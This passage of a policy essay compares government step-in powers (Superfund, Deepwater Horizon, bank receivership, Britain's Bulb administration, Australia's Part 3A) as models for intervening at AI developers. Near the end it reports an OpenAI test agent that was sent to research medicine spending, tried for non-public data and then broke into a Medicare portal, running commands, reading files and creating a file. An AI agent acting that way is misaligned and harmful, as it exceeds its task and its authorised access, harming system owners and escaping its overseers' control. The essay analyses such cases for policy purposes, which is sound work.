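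Settlements are also common. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2009 that 80% of EPA's completed enforcement actions had ended in agreements with the responsible parties. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports that companies and other private parties have committed about $52.5 billion since 1980, with $44.2 billion for site cleanup and the rest to reimburse the government. In fiscal 2025, EPA obtained $714 million in commitments to clean up sites or pay for future work, about four times the $174 million it recovered for past spending. This is roughly what one would expect if the threat of a step-in gets companies to do the work themselves, though it does not show how many would have done so without the threat.

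All these figures exclude sites where there is nobody to pursue. If the responsible companies have gone bankrupt or cannot be found, the trust fund pays what the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) calls "orphan shares". Taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income originally supplied most of the fund. The authority to collect them expired at the end of 1995, and general taxpayers covered most of the gap for more than 25 years.

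Gómez (2025), in *Superfund*, testimony to the Senate on behalf of GAO, reports that annual appropriations for the programme fell from about $2.6 billion in 1999 to $537 million in 2024. Congress began to restore the Superfund taxes in 2021, and they made another $1.44 billion available in 2024. In the meantime, cleanups slowed. EPA officials told GAO that they were taking fewer sites off the national priority list partly because the budget was falling and partly because the remaining sites were harder to clean up. In March 2025 the list still had 1,340 active sites, and 459 had come off it since the programme began.

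It is unclear how much of the delay comes from missing companies. In 2009 GAO found EPA's data too limited to show how many sites had no viable party to help with the cost. It asked EPA to collect and report that information, but EPA declined. Superfund works well against a solvent company but much less well against one that has disappeared, because the threat of a bill is then useless and progress depends on how much Congress is willing to spend.

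### Deepwater Horizon

CERCLA does not cover petroleum. Oil spills come under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and section 311(c) of the Clean Water Act, which give the government even clearer authority to take charge. When a spill is a substantial threat to public health or welfare, the president must direct all federal, state and private efforts to remove it. The company responsible pays for the removal.

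On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well reached the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about 50 miles off Louisiana, and exploded, killing eleven workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured out of the seabed, almost a mile down, for 87 days. BP had strong financial reasons to stop the leak and could pay a bill that eventually reached tens of billions of dollars. The Coast Guard was legally in command from the start, but neither it nor BP had a tool that could close the well.

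President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate, and its report, *Deep Water* (2011), describes a government unprepared to oversee the work. The Coast Guard knew how to skim oil off the surface but knew little about wells. The Minerals Management Service, the one agency that was supposed to understand wells, did not try to tell BP which operations to attempt or to judge whether they were likely to work. The year before, it had also approved BP's spill plan for the Gulf, which discussed protecting walruses, although none live there, and listed as an expert a scientist who had been dead for several years.

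BP therefore stayed in charge of the repair, and it was improvising too. In early May it lowered a steel dome over the main leak, but ice-like crystals of gas and water clogged it. In late May it tried a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well for three days, but the oil pushed the mud back out. For weeks the official estimate of the flow was 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists later concluded that it had begun at around 60,000. The commission thought the low estimates had hampered planning for both attempts.

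Liability may have made things worse in this case. Clean Water Act fines depend on the number of barrels spilled, so BP had a reason to keep the estimate low when engineers most needed an accurate one. In November 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow. An AI developer whose liability depended on how many people exploited a flaw would have a similar reason not to count them carefully.

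Many people wanted the government to take over from BP. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response, answered by asking what he would replace the company with.

The government oversaw BP better once it brought in people who understood the engineering. Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a physicist, arrived in May with scientists from the national laboratories, and after the top kill failed they began requiring BP to justify each step. The commission found that with their help the government could finally supervise BP's decisions properly.

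Their work mattered most in July, when BP fitted a new cap and closed it. If the well was damaged below the seabed, the trapped oil could break out through the rock, where no cap could contain it. Officials and BP had agreed that a pressure above 7,500 pounds per square inch would mean the well was sound, and that they should reopen it if the pressure was below 6,000. The pressure settled at about 6,600. Some government scientists wanted to reopen the well, which would have let the oil flow again. Overnight Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist, modeled the oil reservoir and showed that a sound well could produce that reading if the reservoir had lost pressure during the spill, and the cap stayed shut.

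Afterwards the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had collected revenue from the same companies whose safety it regulated, and gave the two jobs to separate offices. It also began to require companies drilling in deep water to show in advance that they had access to equipment to contain a blowout. Four large oil companies set up the Marine Well Containment Company to keep such equipment ready, and a second industry group did the same. The commission also wanted the government to develop its own expertise in stopping a leak at its source. But private companies still owned the caps and ships, so the reforms made a company less likely to fail to contain a blowout without making the government much more able to take over if it did.

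### A dangerous model compared with a waste site

EPA's threat to step in under Superfund is believable because the agency can carry it out without ruining anyone. It has money to start the work, a right to recover what it spends, and many contractors who can clean up contaminated soil. Congress could give an AI agency the same funding and right to recover costs, perhaps with a levy on developers to fill the fund. Finding contractors would be much harder, because few organizations could retrain a frontier model and most of them compete with its developer. Without its own engineers, even a well-funded agency would have to rely on the developer, as Admiral Allen had to rely on BP to cap the Deepwater Horizon well.

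Unlike a leaking oil well, a model that runs on its developer's own servers can be turned off, and this takes no special skill, as the June order showed. Officials do need skill if they want a repair instead of a halt, or have to decide whether a repair is good enough to end a halt. Chu's scientists are an encouraging precedent because they had no ships or equipment of their own and only had to understand the problem well enough to say no to BP, or to judge whether an alarming reading was actually dangerous. A government testing team that could check a developer's new classifier within a day or two would fill much the same role, and would cost far less than a team able to build the classifier.

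The containment rule is also worth copying. Before a developer releases a model, the regulator could require it to show that it can restrict one capability without shutting down the whole system, or return customers to an older version. This is much easier to require before release than to improvise afterwards. The regulator would have to test the procedure as well as approve the written plan.

None of this helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can copy them and run them on a private machine, so the government has no single site where it can shut the model down. An order can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it can't recall the existing ones, and users can remove their safeguards. Even polluted groundwater is easier to deal with, because it spreads slowly. The government can still protect the likely targets, for instance by helping water utilities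 fix the software that the model can attack. A law modelled on section 107 could charge the developer for that work. This would give developers a strong reason to test a model before publishing it, but it would weigh heavily on small companies and university groups, which could not predict or pay the bill. Taxpayers would then have to cover the orphan shares.

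## Failing banks and energy suppliers: when the managers are replaced

During the Deepwater Horizon spill, the government left BP in charge of the well because it had nobody better to take over. American bank regulators rarely have that problem. They can remove a failing bank's managers on a Friday, and customers can usually use their accounts as normal on Monday. Since 1991, regulators have also had to meet legal deadlines.

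Congress set that timetable, known as prompt corrective action, after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators drew heavy criticism for acting too late against failing lenders. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, generally up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. Banks pay into the fund that covers these deposits, and the fund can lose more the longer a failing bank stays open.

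### From well capitalized to receivership

The trigger is the bank's capital, which is roughly its assets minus its debts. A bank with $100 of loans and $94 of deposits has $6 of capital, so it can lose $6 before its depositors' money is at risk. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* sorts banks into five categories by capital and leaves most of the exact ratios to the regulators. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital category definitions* gives the current ones for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises:

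| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | under 8% | under 6% | under 4.5% | under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | under 6% | under 4% | under 3% | under 3% |

The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The other three divide it by assets weighted for risk, so a government bond counts for less than a loan to a property developer. These three differ in how broadly they define capital. A bank that falls short on any one ratio can be put in a lower category. A bank falls into the fifth category, critically undercapitalized, when its tangible equity (roughly, capital without intangible assets such as goodwill) is 2% of total assets or less.

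Suppose Harbor Bank, an invented lender, has $10 billion in assets and $600 million in capital, all of it tangible, so its leverage ratio is 6%. Suppose also that its risk-weighted ratios are always high enough not to matter. Harbor then loses $150 million on office loans, and its leverage ratio falls to 4.6%. It is now only adequately capitalized, but this has few consequences yet.

Another $100 million loss takes the ratio to 3.6%, and Harbor is undercapitalized. It may not pay dividends, and it may not grow or open branches unless the regulator has accepted its plan for restoring its capital. Harbor generally has 45 days to submit the plan, and the regulator then has about 60 days to decide on it. The regulator may accept only a plan with realistic assumptions. Any company that controls Harbor must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, and is liable for up to 5% of the bank's assets.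 This stage is in effect the cure period. About $42 million of new capital would bring Harbor back to 4%.

If Harbor fails to produce an acceptable plan, or to carry it out, the regulator can treat it as significantly undercapitalized. A further loss of $80 million would also put it in that category, at 2.8%. The regulator must then take at least one action from a list, and the law presumes that it will make the bank sell shares or merge, limit the interest it pays, and restrict its dealings with affiliates. The regulator can also order the election of a new board or the dismissal of directors and senior executives. A dismissal order can cover only people who had been in office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalized, which protects anyone recently brought in to rescue it. A dismissed executive has 10 days to petition for reinstatement, and must prove that staying would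 materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover.

After a further loss of $90 million, Harbor has $180 million of capital, or 1.9% of its assets, and is critically undercapitalized. Within 90 days the regulator must appoint a receiver or a conservator (who tries to keep the bank going), or explain in writing, with the FDIC's agreement, why something else would work better. That explanation expires after another 90 days. If Harbor's capital still averages 2% or less in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell that low, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is a bank that meets several tests of recovery and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

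As receiver, the FDIC takes over from the board and managers, usually sells the deposits and many of the loans to a healthier bank, and pays creditors from what remains. Harbor still has $180 million of capital on paper when the FDIC takes over. Congress intended regulators to close banks at this stage, because a bank that closes before its capital runs out should cost the insurance fund little or nothing.

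### What happened in the financial crisis

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers American banks from the start of 2006 to September 2010. In that time 569 became undercapitalized or worse, and 270 of them failed. Of the other 299, only 30 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period. Every failure caused a loss to the insurance fund, and the median loss was 27.7% of the failed bank's assets. For a bank of Harbor's size that would be about $2.7 billion, even though Harbor's books showed assets worth $180 million more than it owed.

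Another 25 banks failed without first entering the lower categories, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is a weak test of whether the threat of corrective action works, because it includes only banks that failed. It leaves out banks that raised capital early to stay out of the lower categories, and FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for that reason. Officials also liked the 90-day deadline because it gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank and bid more for it, and helped state regulators resist pressure to keep local banks open.

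Much of the problem was timing. Loans go bad before a bank records the loss, and nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy ones. Regulators mostly knew which banks were in trouble. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5% had been on official watch lists, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. Regulators could act early but were not required to until late, and they tended to wait until then. In many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the final days.

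### Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its reported capital had not triggered any of these measures. The bank mainly served technology companies and, according to the Federal Reserve, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited money from their investors. Most of these deposits were above the insurance limit. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that when rates began to rise, the bank removed its hedges, the contracts that protected it against rising rates (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

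A bond that pays 1.5% a year loses value when new bonds pay 4%. With ten years left to run, a $100 bond would sell for about $80. Accounting rules let a bank keep the bond on its books at $100 if it plans to hold it until repayment, since it will then get the full $100. Suppose a bank has $50 billion of these bonds and $8 billion of capital. Selling the bonds would lose it $10 billion and leave it insolvent, but its reported capital is still $8 billion. It can avoid the loss by holding the bonds until repayment, as long as depositors don't withdraw so much money that it has to sell them.

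Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, after the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. California's regulator closed it the next morning and named the FDIC as receiver. GAO found that the bank had strong capital measures in 2022. The government used an emergency exception to protect deposits above the insurance limit, and the FDIC initially estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $20 billion.

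Supervisors had known about some of the weaknesses for years. At the end of 2019 the bank had 17 open supervisory concerns, three of them about liquidity and risk management, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors had not been forceful enough.

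Regulators did have a way around a misleading capital ratio. If a regulator finds, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that a bank is in an unsafe condition, it can treat the bank roughly as if it were one capital category lower. It cannot use this power to move a bank into the critically undercapitalized category, where the receivership deadline applies. The power is also optional, so it depends on regulators being willing to act, which Congress had tried to make unnecessary in 1991.

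In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider adding other measures to the trigger, such as bad loans or heavy concentration in one kind of lending. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 thought the system needed changing. The regulators raised the capital ratios in 2013 but, according to GAO, never added other triggers. Congress had separately told the Federal Reserve to write an early-intervention rule for large bank holding companies, based partly on warning signs other than capital. The Federal Reserve proposed one in 2012 but never finalized it. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to require triggers that do not depend on capital, and it reports that Congress had not acted as of February 2026.

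One reason for this reluctance is that an earlier trigger catches more banks that would have recovered on their own, and it can push them into expensive measures they don't need. Federal Reserve officials also told GAO that fixed criteria would leave examiners too little room for judgment when a new kind of risk appears. But examiners had that room with Silicon Valley Bank, and they still hadn't finished an enforcement action when the bank failed.

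A law that judged AI models by a test score would have a similar weakness. A developer's last official test might show a model refusing 99% of dangerous requests, and that score would stay on file even after somebody published a way around the safeguards. Overdue repairs or repeated failures of the same kind could give earlier warning. The law could require a mild first response to these signs, such as a new test within days, so a false alarm would do little harm.

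### Living wills

The largest banks also have to prepare for their own failure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires them to write resolution plans, usually called living wills, which explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down the rest of the financial system. A plan covers, for example, which parts of the bank could be sold, which computer systems those parts share, and where cash would come from in the meantime.

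The living will requirement has a small backstop. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can jointly reject a plan and, if the bank does not correct it, impose tougher capital rules or limit the bank's growth. If the bank still has not corrected the plan two years later, they can order it to sell parts of its business. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks. Four had fixed the problems by December. Wells Fargo had not, so the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses until it did. It produced an acceptable plan the next spring.

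Resolution plans are less useful when a bank fails in an unexpected way. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan with the FDIC in December 2022. Three months later it collapsed in about two days and failed on a Friday morning, so the FDIC did not have the usual weekend to find a buyer. The FDIC had to run the bank itself for more than two weeks before selling most of it to First Citizens.

### Bulb Energy

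Britain has a form of takeover called special administration for companies that provide essential services. Unlike an ordinary administrator, who works for a failed company's creditors, a special administrator must first keep the service running. Parliament has created versions for water, railways and energy, among others.

Bulb, which sold gas and electricity to about 1.5 million households, was the first energy supplier to go into special administration. Wholesale gas prices soared in 2021 while a government price cap limited what suppliers could charge, and more than two dozen suppliers failed. The energy regulator, Ofgem, normally moves a failed supplier's customers to a competitor, but Bulb had too many for any competitor to take on at short notice when energy cost more than the cap allowed. With the government's consent, Ofgem asked the High Court to appoint special administrators.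 The court appointed a team from Teneo, an advisory firm, on 24 November 2021.

Customers had little reason to notice, because their gas and power came through the same pipes and wires, which Bulb had never owned, and the company's staff went on sending bills and answering the phone. Even the chief executive, Hayden Wood, stayed until the following summer on a salary of £250,000, which annoyed some of the public. The government lent Bulb the money it lacked to buy energy. Ministers decided against buying far ahead at fixed prices, so the cost rose and fell with the market.

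This made the cost very hard to predict. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, put it at £2.2 billion in March 2022 and £6.5 billion that November. Octopus Energy took over Bulb's customers in December, using government money to buy their energy over the winter and agreeing to repay it. Gas prices then fell sharply. In March 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the government had provided about £3 billion and expected to recover all but roughly £250 million. Octopus said in 2024 that it had repaid nearly £3 billion. The final cost was therefore a small fraction of the November forecast, though the government had taken a very large financial risk on gas prices.

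Bulb was in some ways easy to take over because, unlike a frontier AI developer, it sold the same product as its competitors and its staff had no special reason to leave.

### Proposals to take over AI companies

The most detailed proposal to apply these powers to AI is *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* by New Consensus, an American think tank that expects AI investment to collapse. A council of officials would designate companies as systemically important if, for example, hospitals or banks depend on them and could not quickly switch to another supplier. If such a company was "failing or likely to fail", a new federal corporation modelled on the FDIC would take control, remove its management and keep its services running. A failed frontier laboratory would then become a non-profit public research institute focused on safety. Shareholders would get nothing. Premiums from the designated companies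 and taxes on advanced chips and large training runs would pay for the takeover.

Under the proposal, the new corporation could forbid a failing developer to delete its models' weights, even if a contract required deletion. Any sale of those weights in bankruptcy would automatically trigger a national-security review. Designated companies would have to keep technical documentation and copies of their code ready for a successor. New Consensus rejects living wills for AI companies because it sees them as plans for liquidation, but its "conversion planning" would require much of the same preparation.

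However, its trigger is financial, and an AI company's finances are a poor guide to whether its models are dangerous. A developer with $50 billion in the bank could have the water-utility flaw described earlier in its product, and the scheme would not apply to it. The scheme would apply to a developer that had excellent safeguards but too much debt. "Likely to fail" is also a vague test for companies that may lose money for years and survive on new investment, since officials could apply it to almost any of them when the stock market falls.

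A takeover for unsafe conduct would need its own trigger, and there are precedents. American law allows a bank with enough capital to be put into receivership on grounds that include wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order and hiding records from examiners. Britain's water law lets a court put a water company into special administration for a serious enough breach of its main duties, even if it can pay its debts. An equivalent for AI might apply when a developer has disobeyed a repair order that a court has upheld. This process would be slow, but an emergency order could restrict the model in the meantime.

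There is also a case for aiming such powers at the company rather than at a single model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers as organizations, as it does in finance and insurance. Training methods change too fast for a model-based definition to stay accurate, and some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, are not properties of any model. The paper does not propose receivership. But if a danger comes from how a company is run, replacing its managers might remove it, while fixing one model will not.

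### What an administrator would need

An administrator taking over a frontier laboratory would first need control of the model weights. They would have to know where every copy is and who can access it, and be able to change those permissions within hours. The takeover would be a good opportunity to steal the weights, because staff would be distracted and unfamiliar people would be asking for access. Losing the security team in the first week could be worse than leaving the old managers in place.

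An administrator would also need computing power to keep the models running. Many developers rent much of theirs, under contracts that may let the supplier terminate if the developer changes hands or fails. The FDIC can enforce most of a failed bank's contracts despite such clauses. An AI administrator would need the same right, especially where the cloud company competes with the developer and would gain from its collapse. The administrator would still have to pay for the computing, which could cost billions of dollars a year for a frontier developer, so the law would need to provide a fund or a credit line.

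Keeping the researchers would be harder, because nobody can force them to stay. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had full legal authority over the company, as an administrator would. New Consensus would ban mass layoffs at converted companies, but that would not stop researchers from resigning. It would also offer salaries close to private ones but no stock options, which are a large part of many researchers' pay.

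A developer's living will could help with some of this. It might list every copy of the weights, the people whose departure would make a model unsafe to operate, and the contracts that need a clause allowing for an administrator. Regulators could test it by having an outside team restore an older version of a model using only the written instructions.

A monitor would often be a more realistic choice than an administrator. Monitors watch a company from inside and report to a court or agency, while its managers stay in place. In 2012, the Justice Department required HSBC to accept a monitor for five years after the bank had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through its accounts. At an AI developer, a monitor could check on repairs much as Wills's supervisors would, and staff would have much less reason to leave than under an administrator. But a monitor cannot force hostile managers to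 make the repairs, so the agency would still need an enforceable order.

### Paying the owners

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. New Consensus would ban the use of market value. It would base the price on the liquidation value of physical assets, plus software and patents with a record of earning revenue, minus debts. The price would exclude goodwill and expected growth.

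For an insolvent company the difference hardly matters, because its shares are worth little by either method. But a solvent developer might have $30 billion of chips and buildings, $10 billion of proven software and $25 billion of debt, which the formula would value at $15 billion. If investors valued the company at $300 billion, its owners would have a strong claim to nearly that much, and the fund that New Consensus proposes could not easily pay it.

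The compensation owed depends on what the government does with the company. Courts have long allowed governments to stop a harmful use of property without paying for it, so an order to withdraw a dangerous model would probably require no compensation. The government may have to pay if it runs the company. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had seized a mine to avert a wartime strike, and the mine's own managers kept running it on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court still found a taking and made the government pay for losses its decisions had caused. The sum was only about $2,200, but the same rule applied to a frontier developer could cost billions. Turning a profitable laboratory into a public research institute would be an even clearer taking, because the public would keep it.

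Bank owners have had much less success. In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over the seizure of a New York bank, partly because bank investors know that regulators may take control. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It held that pesticide data was property, but that Monsanto could not object to the government disclosing data the company had submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. Congress would therefore be in a stronger position if it created a power to take over AI companies well before anyone needed to use it. People who invested after the law passed would have had warning, though earlier investors would have a better claim to compensation.

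## Australia's power to intervene in a company's computers

Part 3A of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* lets the government send its own specialists into a company's computer systems while leaving the company's managers in place. Replacing the managers would take too long during a cyberattack. The specialists work for the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and defends Australian networks against hackers.

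The Act covers critical infrastructure assets in sectors such as energy, water, banking, health care and data storage. An electricity network, for example, is covered if it serves at least 100,000 customers. The company that runs the asset has primary responsibility for it. Under Part 3A, the government can order the company to act, or act in its place, only in response to a serious incident.

### Directions to the company

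The Minister for Home Affairs must first be satisfied of four things:

- An incident has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- It affects a critical asset, for instance by stopping it from working or exposing its data.
- There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security. (The minister can skip this finding if the incident is part of a declared national emergency.)
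- No existing regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively.

The minister can then authorise the head of the Home Affairs department to use one or more of three powers.

The mildest measure is a direction to give information. It does not require the company to have failed at anything, because officials may need the information to find out whether it has.

A direction to act requires the company to do, or stop doing, something specific. Before giving one, the minister must also find that the company is "unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps" to respond, and that the direction is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Disobeying is a crime with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, though a company that took all reasonable steps to comply has a defence. A company that complies in good faith is not liable for damages, so customers cannot sue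 it for cutting them off if it had to do so to comply.

Suppose an attacker gets into the control system of an electricity network that supplies 300,000 homes. If the company refuses to disconnect the system because it would then have to send crews to every substation, an order may be enough. But if the company agrees to disconnect the affected machines and its engineers cannot work out which ones they are, an order will not help, and someone more skilled has to do the work.

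The "unwilling or unable" test would have been useful when the American government halted Anthropic's models. The two sides still disagree about whether the company had refused to fix the flaw, and an Australian minister would have had to decide that before ordering anything. But the test sets no fixed period for making a repair, so a company that is fixing a flaw slowly might or might not count as unwilling or unable, depending on what the minister thinks is reasonable.

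### When ASD can step in

The step-in power is called an intervention request, because the head of Home Affairs formally asks ASD to intervene. The minister must decide personally whether to authorise it. The four general findings still apply, and so do these conditions:

- The incident is a cyber security incident, which roughly means that someone has accessed, changed or disrupted a computer, its data or its communications without authority.
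- A direction to the company would not be a practical and effective response.
- The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. If several companies are responsible for the asset, the minister considers them together.
- The intervention is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. In judging proportionality, the minister must consider how it would affect the working of the asset and what else might follow from it.
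- Everything ASD will do is of a kind that the Act permits.
- The prime minister and the defence minister both agree. They may do so orally if they make a written record within 48 hours.
- The minister has sent the company a draft and given it 24 hours to respond, unless the delay would make the intervention ineffective.
- The authorisation lasts no more than 20 days. The minister can issue another when it expires, but must take into account how many there have already been.

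ASD may access and modify the company's computers and analyse what is on them. It may copy, alter or delete data and programs, disconnect machines or add its own, and take computers away. Its staff can demand the company's help and entry to its premises, but they cannot demand entry to a home. If the company refuses them entry, police may use reasonable force against property to get them in.

The Act does not authorise force against people. ASD may not hack the attacker in return, or intercept calls and messages where telecommunications law forbids it. When the request ends, ASD must disconnect its equipment and return whatever it took. The minister must end the authorisation early if it is no longer needed to respond to the incident.

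These powers would be poorly suited to an AI developer. They would let ASD copy or delete a model's weights, which may be worth more than everything else the company owns. But ASD can install a program only when it needs one for analysis. To add a safety filter to a model, it would have to argue that doing so altered an existing program or changed how a computer works. It could more easily restore an older version or disconnect the servers.

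A dangerous flaw in a model might not qualify as a cyber security incident. In the earlier water-utility example, users get harmful answers from a model they are authorised to use, and nobody breaks into the developer's computers. The incident would be the attack on the utility. Ministers could send ASD to the utility once an attack was imminent, but other attackers could still get help from the model.

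### Objections to the power

Technology companies including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services objected to these powers while Parliament was considering them in 2020 and 2021. They argued that outsiders who did not know a complicated system could damage it, and that companies would have too little chance to challenge a decision. The government replied that it would intervene only as a last resort. *Government Assistance*, a guide by Home Affairs' Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, still says this, citing the requirement that ministers agree, the limit to computer-related work, and oversight by the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security.

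The worry about damage is reasonable, because ASD will usually know less about a company's network than the people who built it. Officials were in a similar position during the Deepwater Horizon spill, when they knew less about the well than BP did. The technical-feasibility test and the duty of company staff to help should reduce the risk, though a company that opposed the intervention may not help very much. If ASD breaks something, its chief and staff are immune from civil and criminal liability. The Act provides compensation if the government in effect acquires property without fair terms, but this may not cover a ruined database.

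Nothing in Part 3A lets the government bill the company for ASD's work, so a company could wait for a free repair, like the developer in the earlier example whose bill the government pays. I doubt many would, since most companies would pay a lot to keep an intelligence agency out of their computers.

The complaint about judicial review is stronger. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* created Part 3A and exempted decisions made under it from the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, the usual statute for challenging federal decisions. Companies can still argue in court that a minister exceeded the power, but they lose a simpler procedure and the usual right to written reasons. American export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, has a similar exemption.

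Most of the other checks come after the minister has decided. The Inspector-General receives a copy of the authorisation within 48 hours. Within three months of an intervention, ASD must report to the two ministers on what it did and how well it worked, and Home Affairs must report on the incident to Parliament's intelligence committee. These reports may discourage careless use, but they cannot stop a mistaken intervention that is under way.

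### The 2024 changes and the record of use

Part 3A originally applied only to cyber security incidents. CISO2CISO's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022) reproduces the older text, which referred to an incident affecting a single critical asset. Since Parliament amended Part 3A in 2024, any serious incident, including a flood or a physical attack, can justify a direction, and one authorisation can cover several assets. But only a cyber security incident can justify sending in ASD.

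The *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* Act (2024) also extended the law to data storage systems that hold business-critical data, if a problem with them could affect the main asset. A power company's customer database can now count as part of its critical infrastructure even if it is separate from the equipment that supplies electricity. The change followed large thefts of customer data in 2022, including one at the health insurer Medibank that affected about 9.7 million people.

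No use of the three powers appears to have become public. The government could not easily hide a use for long, because its annual report to Parliament must state how many authorisations the minister gave at each level. According to InnovationAus, the first annual report after the 2021 reforms recorded 12 cyber incidents in three months, none of which had a significant impact on a critical asset. With so few serious cases, a lack of interventions would be weak evidence about whether the threat of intervention makes companies act sooner.

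### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website during an internal OpenAI test. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had asked this one to research public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

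The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

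OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the agency did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

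Part 3A would almost certainly not have applied. Assets owned by the federal government are not critical infrastructure under the Act unless the minister has specifically included them. The minister can do that in secret, but there seems to be little reason to do it for an old statistics website. A minor breach would not have met the test of serious harm either. Services Australia began fixing the portal within days of reading the email, so it was willing and able to respond once it knew. The government also did not need emergency powers to instruct its own agency.

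### Reaching the developer

If an agent instead broke into a large privately owned electricity network, all three powers would apply to the network's operator, and ASD could remove the agent's access and repair the damage. Stopping the agent itself would be harder, because it would be running on its developer's computers, probably in the United States.

Part 3A mostly applies to a "relevant entity" for an asset, meaning the company responsible for it, its operator, a managed service provider or an owner with a large enough stake. The developer of an agent that attacks a network is none of these. The Act applies outside Australia, but a computer abroad is not a critical infrastructure asset.

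There may be a way around this. Once an incident has affected a critical asset, the minister can also authorise directions about any other asset that "relates to" a critical sector, and data storage and processing is one of those sectors. The rule excluding foreign computers does not mention this broader group. A minister could argue that a developer's servers belong to it if they process data for Australian customers, and order the developer to shut down the agent. The argument looks weaker for an internal test like OpenAI's, which served no customers in Australia. Even if an Australian court accepted it, enforcing the order against an unwilling American company might depend on American help. The Kill Switch Act, an American bill, is more direct and would have the developer itself carry out a shutdown order.

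The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) had identified part of this gap before the breach. It reported that most respondents thought the law was unprepared for new threats, including AI-enabled attacks and dependence on overseas AI services. Many wanted it to cover AI services and the largest cloud providers. Slay also recommended replacing "light touch" enforcement with real penalties, and adding powers to intervene earlier.

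In March 2026 the government began consulting on changes to a separate power, in section 32 of the Act, which lets the minister direct a critical asset's owner or operator before an incident. At present the minister needs a formal adverse security assessment of the company and must be satisfied that no other regulatory system could be used. Thomsons' *Critical infrastructure security laws to be updated* describes a plan to accept more flexible advice from the domestic intelligence agency and to relax the requirement to rule out other powers. This would make it easier to intervene early at an Australian power company, but would not by itself extend the power to a foreign developer whose AI agent attacks one.

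### What Australia has proposed since the breach

The government's response to the Medicare breach deals with developers more directly. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government's AI Safety Institute would do the testing. Ministers expect to publish more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the law in 2027.

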